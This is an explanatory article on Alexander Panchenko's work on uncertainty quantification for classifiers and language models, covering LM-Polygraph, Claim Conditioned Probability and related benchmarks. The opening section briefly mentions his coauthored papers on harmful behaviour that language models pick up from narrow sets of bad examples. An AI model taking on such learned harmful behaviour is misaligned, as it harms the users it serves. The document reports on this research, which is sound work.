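# Alexander Panchenko on uncertainty estimation and misalignment in language models

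## Panchenko's career and his early work on detecting classifier errors

Alexander Panchenko is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He is a full professor at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) in Moscow. Much of his recent work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With colleagues he has published methods for uncertainty quantification, which means scoring how likely a model's output is to be wrong or poor. He has also co-written papers on text detoxification, the rewriting of abusive sentences in neutral language, and on harmful behaviour that language models pick up from narrow sets of bad examples. Nearly all of these are team papers with other first authors.

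### From word meaning to reliability

Panchenko first studied word meaning. His 2008 graduation thesis at Moscow's Bauman technical university was about building a thesaurus automatically, and his 2013 doctoral thesis at the Université catholique de Louvain covered measures of similarity between words. He then worked with Chris Biemann as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hamburg. On his home page there, *Alexander Panchenko*, he gave his main interest as computational lexical semantics. A typical problem in that field is getting a program to discover from raw text that "bank" has several senses, and then to pick the right one for a given sentence.

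Panchenko began working on uncertainty after he moved to Skoltech. Around 2020, his group there won a share in a Russian Science Foundation grant on uncertainty quantification for neural networks, according to the group's news page. In 2023 he also became head of the natural language processing group at AIRI, a Russian AI research institute, according to AIRI's *Annual report* for that year. His current Skoltech staff page, *Aleksander Panchenko*, lists him as head of the Natural Language Processing Laboratory there.

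Panchenko's public remarks on reliability are mostly short press-release comments about failures that a company running a chatbot would recognise. His co-authored papers are a much fuller guide to his views. In Skoltech's *Neural model seeks ‘inappropriateness’ to reduce chatbot awkwardness* (2021), he described a bot that politely helps a user compare methods of suicide, and said its output is clearly a problem though none of it is toxic. In MTS AI's *AI-Based Profanity Editor*, an undated company page, he worried about the reputational damage when a bot that learned from online text gives a toxic reply. At a planning session in 2025, he argued for strict evaluation and for control of toxicity and factual errors "down to the token level", as Skoltech (2025) paraphrased him.

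The most technical of these comments appears in Skoltech's *Russian researchers have found a way to optimize AI models* (2026). It concerns systems that look up documents and compress them before passing them to a language model. Too much compression removes facts needed for the answer. Panchenko and his colleagues trained a small classifier to detect this before the language model runs, so that the system can go back to the uncompressed text. His work on uncertainty follows the same basic plan of using a score that takes little compute to decide whether to trust something or send it elsewhere.

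### Why a classifier's own probability misleads

The early papers apply this plan to classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. A classifier might decide whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its last step, the softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These look like probabilities, but a top score of 0.97 does not necessarily mean a 97% chance of being right.

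The real chance that the predicted label is correct is usually lower than its score. Training pushes the score of the correct label towards 1 on the training examples, even after the network already gets them right. Ordinary training also doesn't prepare the network for texts unlike any it has seen. The softmax still divides a total of 1 among the known labels, so even a nonsensical text can get a high score for one of them.

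A classifier's mistakes are hard to catch when they rank above correct answers. Overconfidence alone would do little harm, because if a classifier inflated all its scores in the same way, its mistakes would still rank lowest and a user could set a higher threshold.

A classifier can be uncertain because the data are ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The review "Well, that was certainly a film" could be praise or contempt, and more training data would not settle which. But if a classifier trained on film reviews is given a complaint about a dishwasher, more training data of the right kind would reduce its uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only a measure of epistemic uncertainty,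 while detecting errors requires measuring both kinds, because a classifier also gets familiar but ambiguous cases wrong.

In practice, such scores are used for selective prediction, which keeps the model's most certain outputs and passes the rest to a person or another system. If the uncertainty score is good, the errors will be among the outputs passed on.

### Four ways to score doubt

In the 2022 paper, Panchenko and eleven coauthors compared ways of estimating uncertainty in Transformers, the type of neural network underlying modern language models. The models they tested were small by current standards (the main one, ELECTRA, had 110 million parameters), and the work is now mainly of historical interest.

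The simplest method, softmax response, subtracts the highest label probability from 1. It requires no extra computation and serves as the baseline for the other methods.

During training, many networks randomly switch off some of their neurons (dropout) so that they don't depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps this on after training and runs the same text through the network 20 times, with different neurons switched off each time. If the answers vary, the model is uncertain. One score averages the probabilities over the passes and subtracts the highest average from 1. Another measures how much the probabilities vary. A third, BALD, takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes. The paper describes BALD as a measure of total uncertainty and the averaged probability as a measure of missing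 knowledge, but it seems to have swapped the two. BALD is zero whenever all the passes give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities favor no answer, so it measures disagreement between passes and hence missing knowledge.

A deep ensemble gets its variety from several models trained separately, in this case five, each on a random 90% of the data. Ensembles have a good record, but using one means training, storing and running all five models.

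Panchenko had already worked on reducing this sort of cost. In *How Certain Is Your Transformer?* (2021), Shelmanov and colleagues, Panchenko among them, applied dropout only in the last layer, so that the bulk of the network runs once. By the later paper's account, this added less than 0.5% of the extra computation of full Monte Carlo dropout. They also chose the neurons with a determinantal point process, a way of sampling varied subsets. It picks a set $S$ of neurons with probability

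$$P(S) = \frac{\det(C_S)}{\det(C + I)},$$

where $C$ holds the correlations between neurons, $C_S$ is the part of it that covers the chosen set, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The determinant on top shrinks when the chosen neurons duplicate one another, so the sampling favours neurons that behave differently. The 2022 paper added a second round of selection, to make the subsets differ more from each other. On paraphrase detection, the variant that repeated the same sampling step still did no better than plain softmax unless the team also changed how the classifier was trained.

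The fourth method drops repeated predictions altogether and measures how far a new text lies from the training data. Inside the network each text becomes a list of numbers, $h$, which one can picture as a point in space. Training texts with the same label form a cloud of points around a centre, $\mu_c$. The uncertainty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the new point to the nearest centre:

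$$u(x) = \min_{c}\,(h-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training points spread in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes a given distance count for less in directions where the points vary more. The method needs only one pass through the network.

The method works only if distances inside the network reflect how different the texts are, and a network can place very different texts close together or near-identical ones far apart. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore added spectral normalization. At every training step, they divided the weights of one layer near the output by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input. Earlier work had proved that this kind of control preserves distances in residual networks, a simpler design common in image recognition. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that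 the proof does not carry over in general to the attention blocks of a Transformer, so the case for using the method on their models is empirical.

### What the tests found

The tests covered three text classification tasks: recognising paraphrases (the MRPC dataset), judging sentiment (SST-2) and judging grammatical acceptability (CoLA). They also covered named entity recognition (CoNLL-2003), in which the model labels each token as part of the name of a person, place or organisation, or as not part of a name. The team ran every experiment six times with different random seeds.

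Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve. They sorted the test cases from most to least certain, accepted them one by one, and tracked how the errors built up. A smaller area is better because it means the errors come later. The area also depends on how many errors the model makes in total, so figures from different datasets are not comparable. The table gives averages for ELECTRA, and its dropout and ensemble rows use averaged probabilities.

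| Method | Paraphrase (MRPC) | Sentiment (SST-2) | Grammar (CoLA) | Names, per token (CoNLL-2003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 22.32 | 17.93 | 49.48 | 6.08 |
| Softmax response, trained with confident-error penalty | 14.62 | 14.56 | 56.97 | 6.84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.38 | 14.00 | 42.95 | 6.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 13.01 | 12.13 | 43.73 | 4.16 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.69 | 13.08 | 41.73 | 10.33 |
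| Mahalanobis distance, spectral normalization | 13.44 | 11.77 | 40.07 | 7.21 |
| Mahalanobis distance, spectral normalization, trained with metric penalty | 12.04 | 12.05 | 39.37 | 6.90 |

The main result is a 46% drop on paraphrases, from 22.32 to 12.04. This required both a better distance formula and a "metric" penalty during training, which pulls texts with the same label together inside the network and pushes texts with different labels apart. Without the penalty, the figure was 13.44. With spectral normalization also removed, it was 13.69, and the difference between these two figures is well within the variation between runs.

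The paraphrase results in the table's second row weaken the case for the distance method. A training penalty alone, applied when the model is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one, brought softmax response down to 14.62, about three quarters of the way to the best result. The baseline also varied widely on this dataset, with a standard deviation of 8.08 across the six runs. A good part of the improvement on paraphrases therefore probably comes from training the classifier differently. But the same penalty made softmax response worse on grammar (56.97 against 49.48), whereas the distance method beat the baseline on all three classification tasks. That consistency is the better argument for the method, along with its needing far less computation than five models or 20 passes.

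Vazhentsev and colleagues also simulated selective prediction on the paraphrase data. The classifier alone was 88.4% accurate. Giving human annotators the 20% of cases that Monte Carlo dropout rated most uncertain raised the combined accuracy to 96.0%, compared with 95.6% for the deep ensemble and 95.2% for the distance method, which takes little compute. The simulation assumed that the annotators would label every case correctly, which real annotators would not do with borderline paraphrases.

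These gains look smaller when compared with the alternatives. Handing over a random 20% would give about 90.7%, since it removes a fifth of the errors, and plain softmax response gives about 94.7%. Most of the benefit comes from using any sensible ranking, and the distance method adds half a percentage point to softmax. The test set has only about 400 sentence pairs, so half a point is two pairs, and Monte Carlo dropout's lead over softmax is about five. At a 40% handover, the distance method scored highest at 98.5%, against 98.2% for the ensemble and 96.8% for softmax, but these differences also amount to only a few pairs.

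The methods that need little compute did poorly on named entity recognition. When the team scored each token separately, only the deep ensemble clearly beat softmax response (4.02 against 6.08, using the variance between its members as the score). Every version of the distance method did worse than softmax response. SNGP, a related distance-based technique, did far worse at 56.43, which the team attributed to its being designed to classify whole texts rather than label sequences. When the team instead counted a sentence as wrong if any of its tokens was wrong, the distance method beat softmax response but still trailed the ensemble.

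There is also no single best way to compute uncertainty from an ensemble's predictions. The variance score that worked best on names reached only 20.70 on paraphrases, barely better than softmax. Anyone choosing a method from this study would have to test it on their own task first.

According to AIRI's 2023 report, a medical diagnostic system in Moscow clinics uses a new uncertainty estimation method developed by groups led by Panchenko, Artem Shelmanov and Elena Tutubalina, though the entry includes no accuracy figures. The same groups combined two existing methods into a hybrid for ambiguous tasks such as judging toxicity. AIRI says the hybrid could outperform deep ensembles on these tasks with much less computation.

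Uncertainty is harder to estimate for generated text than for classification. A classifier has a short list of possible answers, and each is either right or wrong. A language model asked for the capital of Australia can write "Canberra" or "It's Canberra", and the probability splits between them although both are correct. A long answer can also be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* warns that techniques built for classification may be inadequate for generated text. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness* adapts Mahalanobis distance by computing it for each token at several layers of the model, then training a linear regression to turn the distances into one score. Panchenko next co-authored *LM-Polygraph* (Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced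 a shared toolkit for generated text.

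## The LM-Polygraph toolkit and what its benchmark found

A language model assigns a probability to each token it generates, so a scoring method has to combine hundreds of probabilities into one number for a long answer. The method also can't compare the answer with every alternative, because the number of possible texts is practically endless. The probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording, such as whether to write "Canberra" or "It's Canberra", as well as uncertainty about the facts.

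By 2023 researchers had proposed many ways around these problems, but they had tested them on different data with different measures, so it was hard to tell which worked. Fadeeva and colleagues gathered the methods into one Python library, LM-Polygraph. A user picks a model, a method and a question, and the library returns the answer with an uncertainty score. The toolkit included a benchmark for comparing methods on equal terms and a chat demo that showed a confidence score with each answer. It is named after the lie detector because the paper calls language models "natural (if 'unintentional') liars" and proposes using hidden signals to tell when not to trust them.

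Fadeeva and colleagues argue that word filters, rewriting and further training cannot fully eliminate hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact), and that a confidence score would at least warn the user. Their experiments measured how well the toolkit's scores rank outputs by quality, but did not test whether people who saw the scores made better decisions. Their project page now lists the demo as obsolete and unsupported, but the library has kept growing. Version 0.5.0 includes more methods and works with any online model that uses OpenAI's interface.

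### Five ways to score the same answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". The numbers in this example are invented.

The simplest score is sequence probability, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x), \qquad U(x) = 1 - P(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $L$ is its number of tokens, and $y_{<l}$ denotes the tokens already written. If "Canberra" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.72 and uncertainty 0.28. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model calculates the token probabilities anyway. But the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens has probability 0.37 even if each token has probability 0.99. Perplexity, a related score, corrects for length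 by averaging the log probabilities over the tokens.

Semantic entropy deals with the problem of wording. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. Say that ten attempts give "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" four times and "Sydney" twice. If $p_m$ is the share of answers in group $m$, the score is

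$$U = -\sum_m p_m \ln p_m$$

Treating all three strings as different gives 1.05. Grouping them by meaning leaves shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the score falls to 0.50. (This version needs only the text. The original method also uses the model's probabilities for each answer.)

The degree matrix skips the grouping and compares every pair of answers. With $K$ answers and a similarity $S_{ij}$ between answers $i$ and $j$, the score is

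$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}$$

The version that did best in the benchmark defines similarity as the probability that one answer follows from the other (entailment). If this is 1 for answers that agree and 0 for the rest, the eight Canberra answers add 64 to the sum and the two Sydney answers add 4, so the uncertainty is 0.32. A version that needs less compute measures word overlap instead. It gives "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" a similarity of only 0.5, which raises the uncertainty to 0.48. All methods based on repeated answers miss errors the model makes every time, so ten answers of "Sydney" would get an uncertainty of zero.

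Density methods, such as the Mahalanobis distance used in the earlier classifier work, measure how far a text lies from the training data. A question about capital cities probably resembles that data, so its score would be low even if the model gave Canberra and Sydney similar probabilities.

The last approach is to prompt the model to assess its own answer. In P(True), the prompt is whether the answer is true, and the probability of the token "True" is the confidence score. A simpler variant is to prompt the model to state its confidence as a number.

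Sequence probability and density are white-box methods, which need the model's probabilities or internal states. The degree matrix and stated confidence are black-box methods, which need only the text. P(True) normally needs probabilities, but a black-box version prompts the model repeatedly and counts how often it outputs "True".

### Measuring whether a score is any good

The toolkit compares methods by their Prediction Rejection Ratio (PRR). To compute it, one removes the most uncertain outputs step by step and tracks the average quality of those that remain. With a good score this average climbs quickly, and the area under the curve is large. PRR places that area between two reference points:

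$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose random rejection gives an area of 0.60, perfect rejection 0.90 and the method 0.78. The PRR is then 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6, so the method achieves 60% of the possible improvement. A negative PRR means the method does worse than rejecting outputs at random.

PRR depends on how one measures quality. The 2023 experiments, on two 7-billion-parameter models, used ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping words, and BERTScore, which compares texts with a language model. Word overlap can be a very poor measure of quality, since adding "not" to a correct sentence reverses its meaning but barely changes the overlap. The later benchmark therefore mainly used AlignScore, which uses a separate model to score how well the output agrees with the reference answer.

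### Results on whole answers

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) published the larger study, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, again with Panchenko as a coauthor. It appeared in a journal in 2025. For whole answers, they used seven datasets: questions about a conversation (CoQA), trivia (TriviaQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8k), news summaries (XSum) and two sets of translations into English. They ran separate tests for single claims in four languages. The white-box tests used Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, both without instruction tuning (the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests). The black-box tests used the tuned versions and GPT-4o-mini.

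The table gives PRR for Mistral. Quality means accuracy for the exam and mathematics tasks, and AlignScore for the others. SAR, another method based on repeated answers, gives more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning and raises the confidence of answers that resemble each other.

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8k | XSum | French–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
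| Sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| SAR | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Degree matrix (entailment) | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Mahalanobis distance | -0.04 | -0.14 | -0.04 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| P(True) | -0.06 | -0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | -0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

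Sequence probability does surprisingly well on the four question-answering datasets. Its average PRR of 0.48 ties for first place with SAR and Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), a method built for single claims. It also ties for first on Stable LM, at 0.43. Vashurin and colleagues point out that many earlier studies left out this baseline and compared new methods with weaker ones. P(True) mostly does no better than random on these two models.

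The study also grouped outputs by length. On outputs of one or two characters, sequence probability has a PRR of 0.71, against 0.64 for the degree matrix. On the longest outputs, from 211 to about 1,000 characters, the PRR of sequence probability drops to 0.26, while that of the degree matrix is 0.63. Vashurin and colleagues therefore recommend probability-based methods for short answers and methods that use repeated answers for long ones, with SAR as a solid choice for both.

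The evidence for the advice on long outputs is weaker than these figures suggest. For outputs of 139 to 210 characters, the degree matrix reaches a PRR of 0.78. But on the summary and translation datasets, which probably supply most outputs of that length, its PRR never exceeds 0.31 under the same quality measure. This is probably because the length groups mix tasks. Summaries averaged below 0.1 on AlignScore and translations above 0.8, so a method could get a high PRR just by giving summaries more uncertainty than translations, without helping anyone find the bad translations.

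The results for individual tasks don't show a simple effect of length either. GSM8k has the longest reference answers of the seven datasets, yet sequence probability beats the degree matrix there on both models (0.47 to 0.34 on Mistral). For translation, which method does better depends on the quality measure. Under COMET, a measure designed for translation, sequence probability does better on Mistral, by 0.31 to 0.22 for French and 0.45 to 0.34 for German. The case for repeated answers is strongest for summaries, where sequence probability is nearly useless.

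### Turning raw scores into readable confidence

Raw uncertainty scores can rank answers but mean little to a user. In the 2023 paper's code example, a model answers "Who is George Bush?" with "President of the United States", and the answer gets an uncertainty score of -6.86. Simply rescaling such scores to between 0 and 1 makes them look like probabilities but doesn't make them accurate.

Vashurin and colleagues instead used isotonic calibration. They recorded the uncertainty and quality of outputs for examples with known reference answers, then fitted a curve on which confidence never rises as uncertainty increases. Suppose outputs with uncertainty near 0.2 averaged 0.70 in quality, and an equal number near 0.3 averaged 0.80. Because quality rose with uncertainty, the method merges the two groups at 0.75. It then connects such points with sloping lines. A new output gets the confidence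 the curve shows for its uncertainty, and 0.75 means that outputs with similar uncertainty averaged about 0.75 in quality.

Calibration should not affect PRR because the curve preserves the order of the outputs, and for nearly all methods PRR changed by at most 0.001. For almost every method, the calibrated scores also matched actual quality much better than the rescaled scores did. However, the calibration examples came from the same datasets as the test examples, so this doesn't show that the confidence scores would match quality as well on new kinds of questions.

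Good calibration is also not enough. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that if a model is right 70% of the time, giving every answer a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. They tested a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters on short factual questions. They used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Agreement among 16 answers scored 0.825, a version of P(True) scored 0.596, and stated confidence scored 0.559. The last two methods gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1.

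Even agreement, the best of the three scores, does not behave like a proper probability. Matta and colleagues gave the model two-step questions, and then only the second step with the answer to the first filled in. The second version is easier, yet confidence was lower on it in 31% of cases.

### Other methods and newer models

The main objection to LM-Polygraph's scope is that it covers only uncertainty-based methods. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025), who built the rival library *TruthTorchLM*, note that LM-Polygraph leaves out detectors trained on labelled answers, checks against documents, and tools such as web search. These can matter a lot, because a search can catch an error that the model makes with full confidence. In their tests on LLaMA-3 8B, a trained detector called LARS had a PRR of 0.783 on trivia and 0.719 on school mathematics, compared with 0.679 and 0.590 for SAR, the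 best method without such training. The advantage disappeared on long biographies, where LARS scored 0.391 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.460. Trained detectors therefore seem useful when labelled answers exist for the task, but they are not a general replacement for uncertainty-based methods.

Yaldiz and colleagues also got much better results from P(True) than the benchmark had, with a PRR of 0.485 on trivia. Vashurin and colleagues had suggested that their models might be too small to detect gaps in their own knowledge. But LLaMA-3 8B is about the same size as Mistral 7B, so size can't be the whole explanation. Instruction tuning may explain part of the difference, since untuned models are less suited to judging an answer on request. The benchmark results offer some support for this. On trivia, the tuned Mistral reached 0.35 with the black-box version of P(True), while the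 untuned one got -0.12 with the standard version.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct check on newer models. It compares 16 methods on direct answers to trivia, mathematics and coding questions. Averaged over seven measures, the degree matrix and a closely related method ranked best, followed by sequence probability, then P(True) and stated confidence. This broadly agrees with the earlier benchmark, but the ranking covers only four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and results differed widely between them. On trivia with Llama 3.2 1B, the degree matrix had an AUROC of 0.81 and sequence probability 0.62. On trivia with Qwen3 4B, the degree matrix had 0.76, sequence probability 0.85 and P(True) 0.86. On coding questions with Qwen3 4B, the degree matrix did no better than guessing.

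Ou and colleagues also tested the much larger DeepSeek-V3 but left it out of the overall ranking. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is still unclear which method to use for them.

Panchenko's later work shows how much a method's score depends on the model. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, including Panchenko, 2026) reports a PRR of 0.90 for sequence probability on GSM8k with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the benchmark, the same method scored 0.47 with Mistral and 0.35 with Stable LM. The prompts may have differed too, but this gap is far larger than most gaps between good methods on the same model. The 0.90 score is another sign that sequence probability can work on long answers.

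### Letting language models design the methods

The main aim of that paper was to automate the invention of new methods. The search begins with sequence probability, written as a short Python program. In each round, a language model receives one to four earlier programs with their scores and writes new ones, usually two. The system tests these on factual claims from the PopQA dataset and adds them to the pool, where better programs are more likely to serve as later examples. Most runs lasted 500 rounds.

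This worked well on single claims. The best program improved the average AUROC over nine datasets by 6.7% relative to the baseline, although the search had used only one of them. The best programs beat sequence probability by a statistically significant margin on six of the nine. The 6.7% figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the program that did best of 46 on the test data, and a typical program gained less.

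On whole answers, programs evolved specifically for that task barely beat sequence probability, reaching an average PRR of 0.546 against 0.544. Many programs evolved on claims did worse than sequence probability. An existing hand-designed method, RAUQ, also scored 0.546, but it needs access to the model's attention maps, which record how much weight the model gives to earlier tokens as it processes each one.

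The prompt asked the language models for at most three features, meaning separate quantities computed from the model's signals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed within this limit, and its programs often gave more weight to the last tokens of a claim. Anthropic's Claude models exceeded the limit, and their best program combined 36 features. That program performed well on new datasets, but an ordinary logistic regression on the same features did about equally well, so the search may not have been needed to find the weights.

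Seleznyov and colleagues also varied the programs' inputs. With detailed token probabilities, the search raised AUROC on PopQA from 0.741 to 0.783. With attention maps, it reached only 0.751, and hidden states gave no improvement. This suggests that token probabilities contain most of the signal that simple programs can use, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, the only model whose signals the team tested.

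## Checking single claims and learning when errors carry forward

If a biography has thirty correct facts and one wrong date, a single score for the whole answer is of limited use because it doesn't show the reader which statement to check. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) therefore scores each atomic claim (a single checkable statement) separately. Panchenko is one of the paper's twelve coauthors.

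Their system uses GPT-4 to split the finished text into claims, then matches the words of each claim to the tokens in the original. It combines the token scores into one score per claim and highlights the claims whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In the paper's example, a generated biography of Madonna wrongly credits her with 20 Grammy awards. The team's new score flags that number, while plain token probability flags a correct claim.

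### Separating doubt about facts from doubt about words

A language model can give a word in a biography a low probability for three reasons. It may be about equally likely to give the person's job or her birthplace next, which is uncertainty about which claim to make. It may split the probability between "doctor" and "physician", which is uncertainty about wording. Or it may split the probability between "doctor" and "lawyer", which is uncertainty about the fact and the only one of the three that suggests the claim might be false.

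Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing, which removes much of the uncertainty about wording. Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced, also removes uncertainty about which claim to make. It estimates how probable the stated meaning is, given that the model is making this kind of claim.

Suppose a model has written "She worked as a" and continues with "doctor". CCP takes the ten most probable words at that point, "doctor" included, and tries each of them in the same place. A separate entailment model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, compares each version with the original. "She worked as a physician" implies the original, so "physician" counts as having the same meaning. "She worked as a lawyer" contradicts it. "She worked as a respected" does neither, so CCP leaves "respected" out of the calculation. The score for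 the word is then

$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{\text{same meaning}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{\text{same meaning}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j}) + \sum_{\text{contradicting}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

where $x_{<j}$ is the text so far and $x_j^k$ is the $k$-th candidate word. To take invented numbers, let "doctor" have probability 0.4 and "physician" 0.1, so that the words with the same meaning total 0.5. Contradicting words total 0.3 and unrelated words 0.2. CCP is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625, well above the 0.4 that the model gave to "doctor" alone.

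For a whole claim, the method multiplies the scores of its words and subtracts the product from 1:

$$U(C) = 1 - \prod_{j \in C} \mathrm{CCP}(x_j)$$

Function words such as "she", "as" and "a" automatically get a CCP of 1. If "worked" scores 0.96, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.96 × 0.625 = 0.4.

CCP depends heavily on the entailment model. A word with a probability of only 0.05 gets a perfect CCP if the entailment model finds that none of the other candidates contradicts it. That is the right result when the other candidates would start different claims, but the word also gets a perfect CCP when the model misses a contradiction. The model also has to judge unfinished sentences, which it wasn't trained to do. Fadeeva and colleagues list this as a limitation, and their tests suggest that it matters. When they gave the model the whole preceding sentence instead of just the claim's words,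 CCP's accuracy measure dropped by more than 0.07, about as much as its usual lead over simpler methods.

### The biography tests

The team asked seven language models for biographies of 100 famous people, in English, Chinese, Arabic or Russian. Labels for the English claims came mainly from FactScore, an automatic fact-checker that looks up each claim in Wikipedia and uses ChatGPT to judge whether the text supports it. For the other languages, two people checked each claim against Wikipedia, and a claim counted as supported only if both agreed.

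The main measure was ROC-AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the share of pairs of one false and one true claim in which the method gives the false claim the higher uncertainty. Two false claims and three true ones make six pairs, so a method that ranks five of them correctly scores 0.83. In the table, sequence probability is calculated from only the claim's own words, and token entropy uses the most spread-out word distribution in the claim.

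| Model and language | CCP | Sequence probability | Token entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B, English | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, English | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
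| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

CCP comes first in every row, which is good evidence that removing irrelevant doubt helps. But the scores are modest, since a score of 0.66 means that about one pair in three is in the wrong order.

The results are weakest for the two OpenAI models. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Fadeeva and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface returned only five candidate words instead of ten, but using five in their other tests lowered ROC-AUC by only 0.02. They attribute the GPT-4 result to the small number of false claims, which makes ROC-AUC noisier but doesn't by itself push it towards 0.5. These models' probabilities may contain less information about their errors.

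The paper's most striking result is that CCP beat FactScore by 0.78 to 0.72 on 100 human-labelled English claims from Vicuna, even though only FactScore can use Wikipedia. This is weak evidence that CCP is better. In the automatically labelled English data at most 29% of claims were false, so the sample probably contains fewer than 30 false claims, and a gap of 0.06 could easily be chance. FactScore also gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so it can't rank claims within each group, which puts it at a disadvantage on a ranking measure. And the sample seems to have been easy for CCP, which scored 0.74 on it against FactScore's labels but 0.66 on Vicuna's biographies as a whole.

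CCP performed better in the single-claim tests of the later LM-Polygraph benchmark. For English text from Mistral 7B, it scored 0.74 against 0.65 for sequence probability.

A better formula cannot make up for facts the language model never learned. Fadeeva and colleagues caution that the score reflects only the model's internal state. It is of little use for events after the model's training data ends, and it can miss falsehoods that the model learned as facts. They intend the score to point people to risky passages.

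### Speed and false alarms in later tests

Fadeeva and colleagues reported that CCP added 8% to the running time of Mistral 7B, or 3% with a much smaller entailment model that worked equally well. These figures exclude the time spent splitting the text into claims and matching them to tokens.

Independent tests found a much higher overhead. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark by Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, a version of CCP took 3,410 seconds to score text that the language models had generated in 2,758 seconds, an overhead of 124%. Splitting the text into claims accounted for little of this, since the benchmark's own tool did it in six seconds. Part of the difference may come from the models tested, because some were smaller than Mistral 7B, and checking adds proportionally more time when a model writes faster. The accuracy results did support CCP. Its ROC-AUC was 0.772, compared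 with 0.746 for SAR (which weights tokens by how much meaning they carry) and 0.732 for a method that uses only token probabilities. That last method added just 0.5% to the running time, so CCP took far more time for a gain of 0.04.

In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the idea behind CCP without the entailment model. Their method, KTC, detects contradictions with word statistics from Wikipedia. If a model has written "$1," and is choosing between "699" and "499", the two candidates usually appear next to the same words, because either could replace the other in a sentence. KTC treats a large overlap in neighbours as a sign of contradiction. Synonyms also share neighbours, so KTC could mistake them for contradictions, but on 100 test pairs of synonyms the team found much less apparent contradiction than between other related words.

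KTC then builds a network in which the link between two candidates is strong if they don't contradict each other. With $A$ as the matrix of link strengths and $D$ as the diagonal matrix of each candidate's total, it computes

$$\kappa = e^{-\tau (D - A)}, \qquad M = \frac{\Pi^{1/2}\,\kappa\,\Pi^{1/2}}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Pi^{1/2}\,\kappa\,\Pi^{1/2})}, \qquad \mathrm{KTC} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

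Here $\Pi$ holds the candidates' probabilities on its diagonal, $\tau$ is an adjustable parameter, and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M$. The exponential blends strongly linked candidates, so they count less as separate options. For ten equally likely candidates and $\tau = 0.3$, KTC is 2.30 if all contradict one another and 1.30 if none do. KTC therefore reduces the harmless doubt between candidates that don't contradict one another, whereas CCP would remove it.

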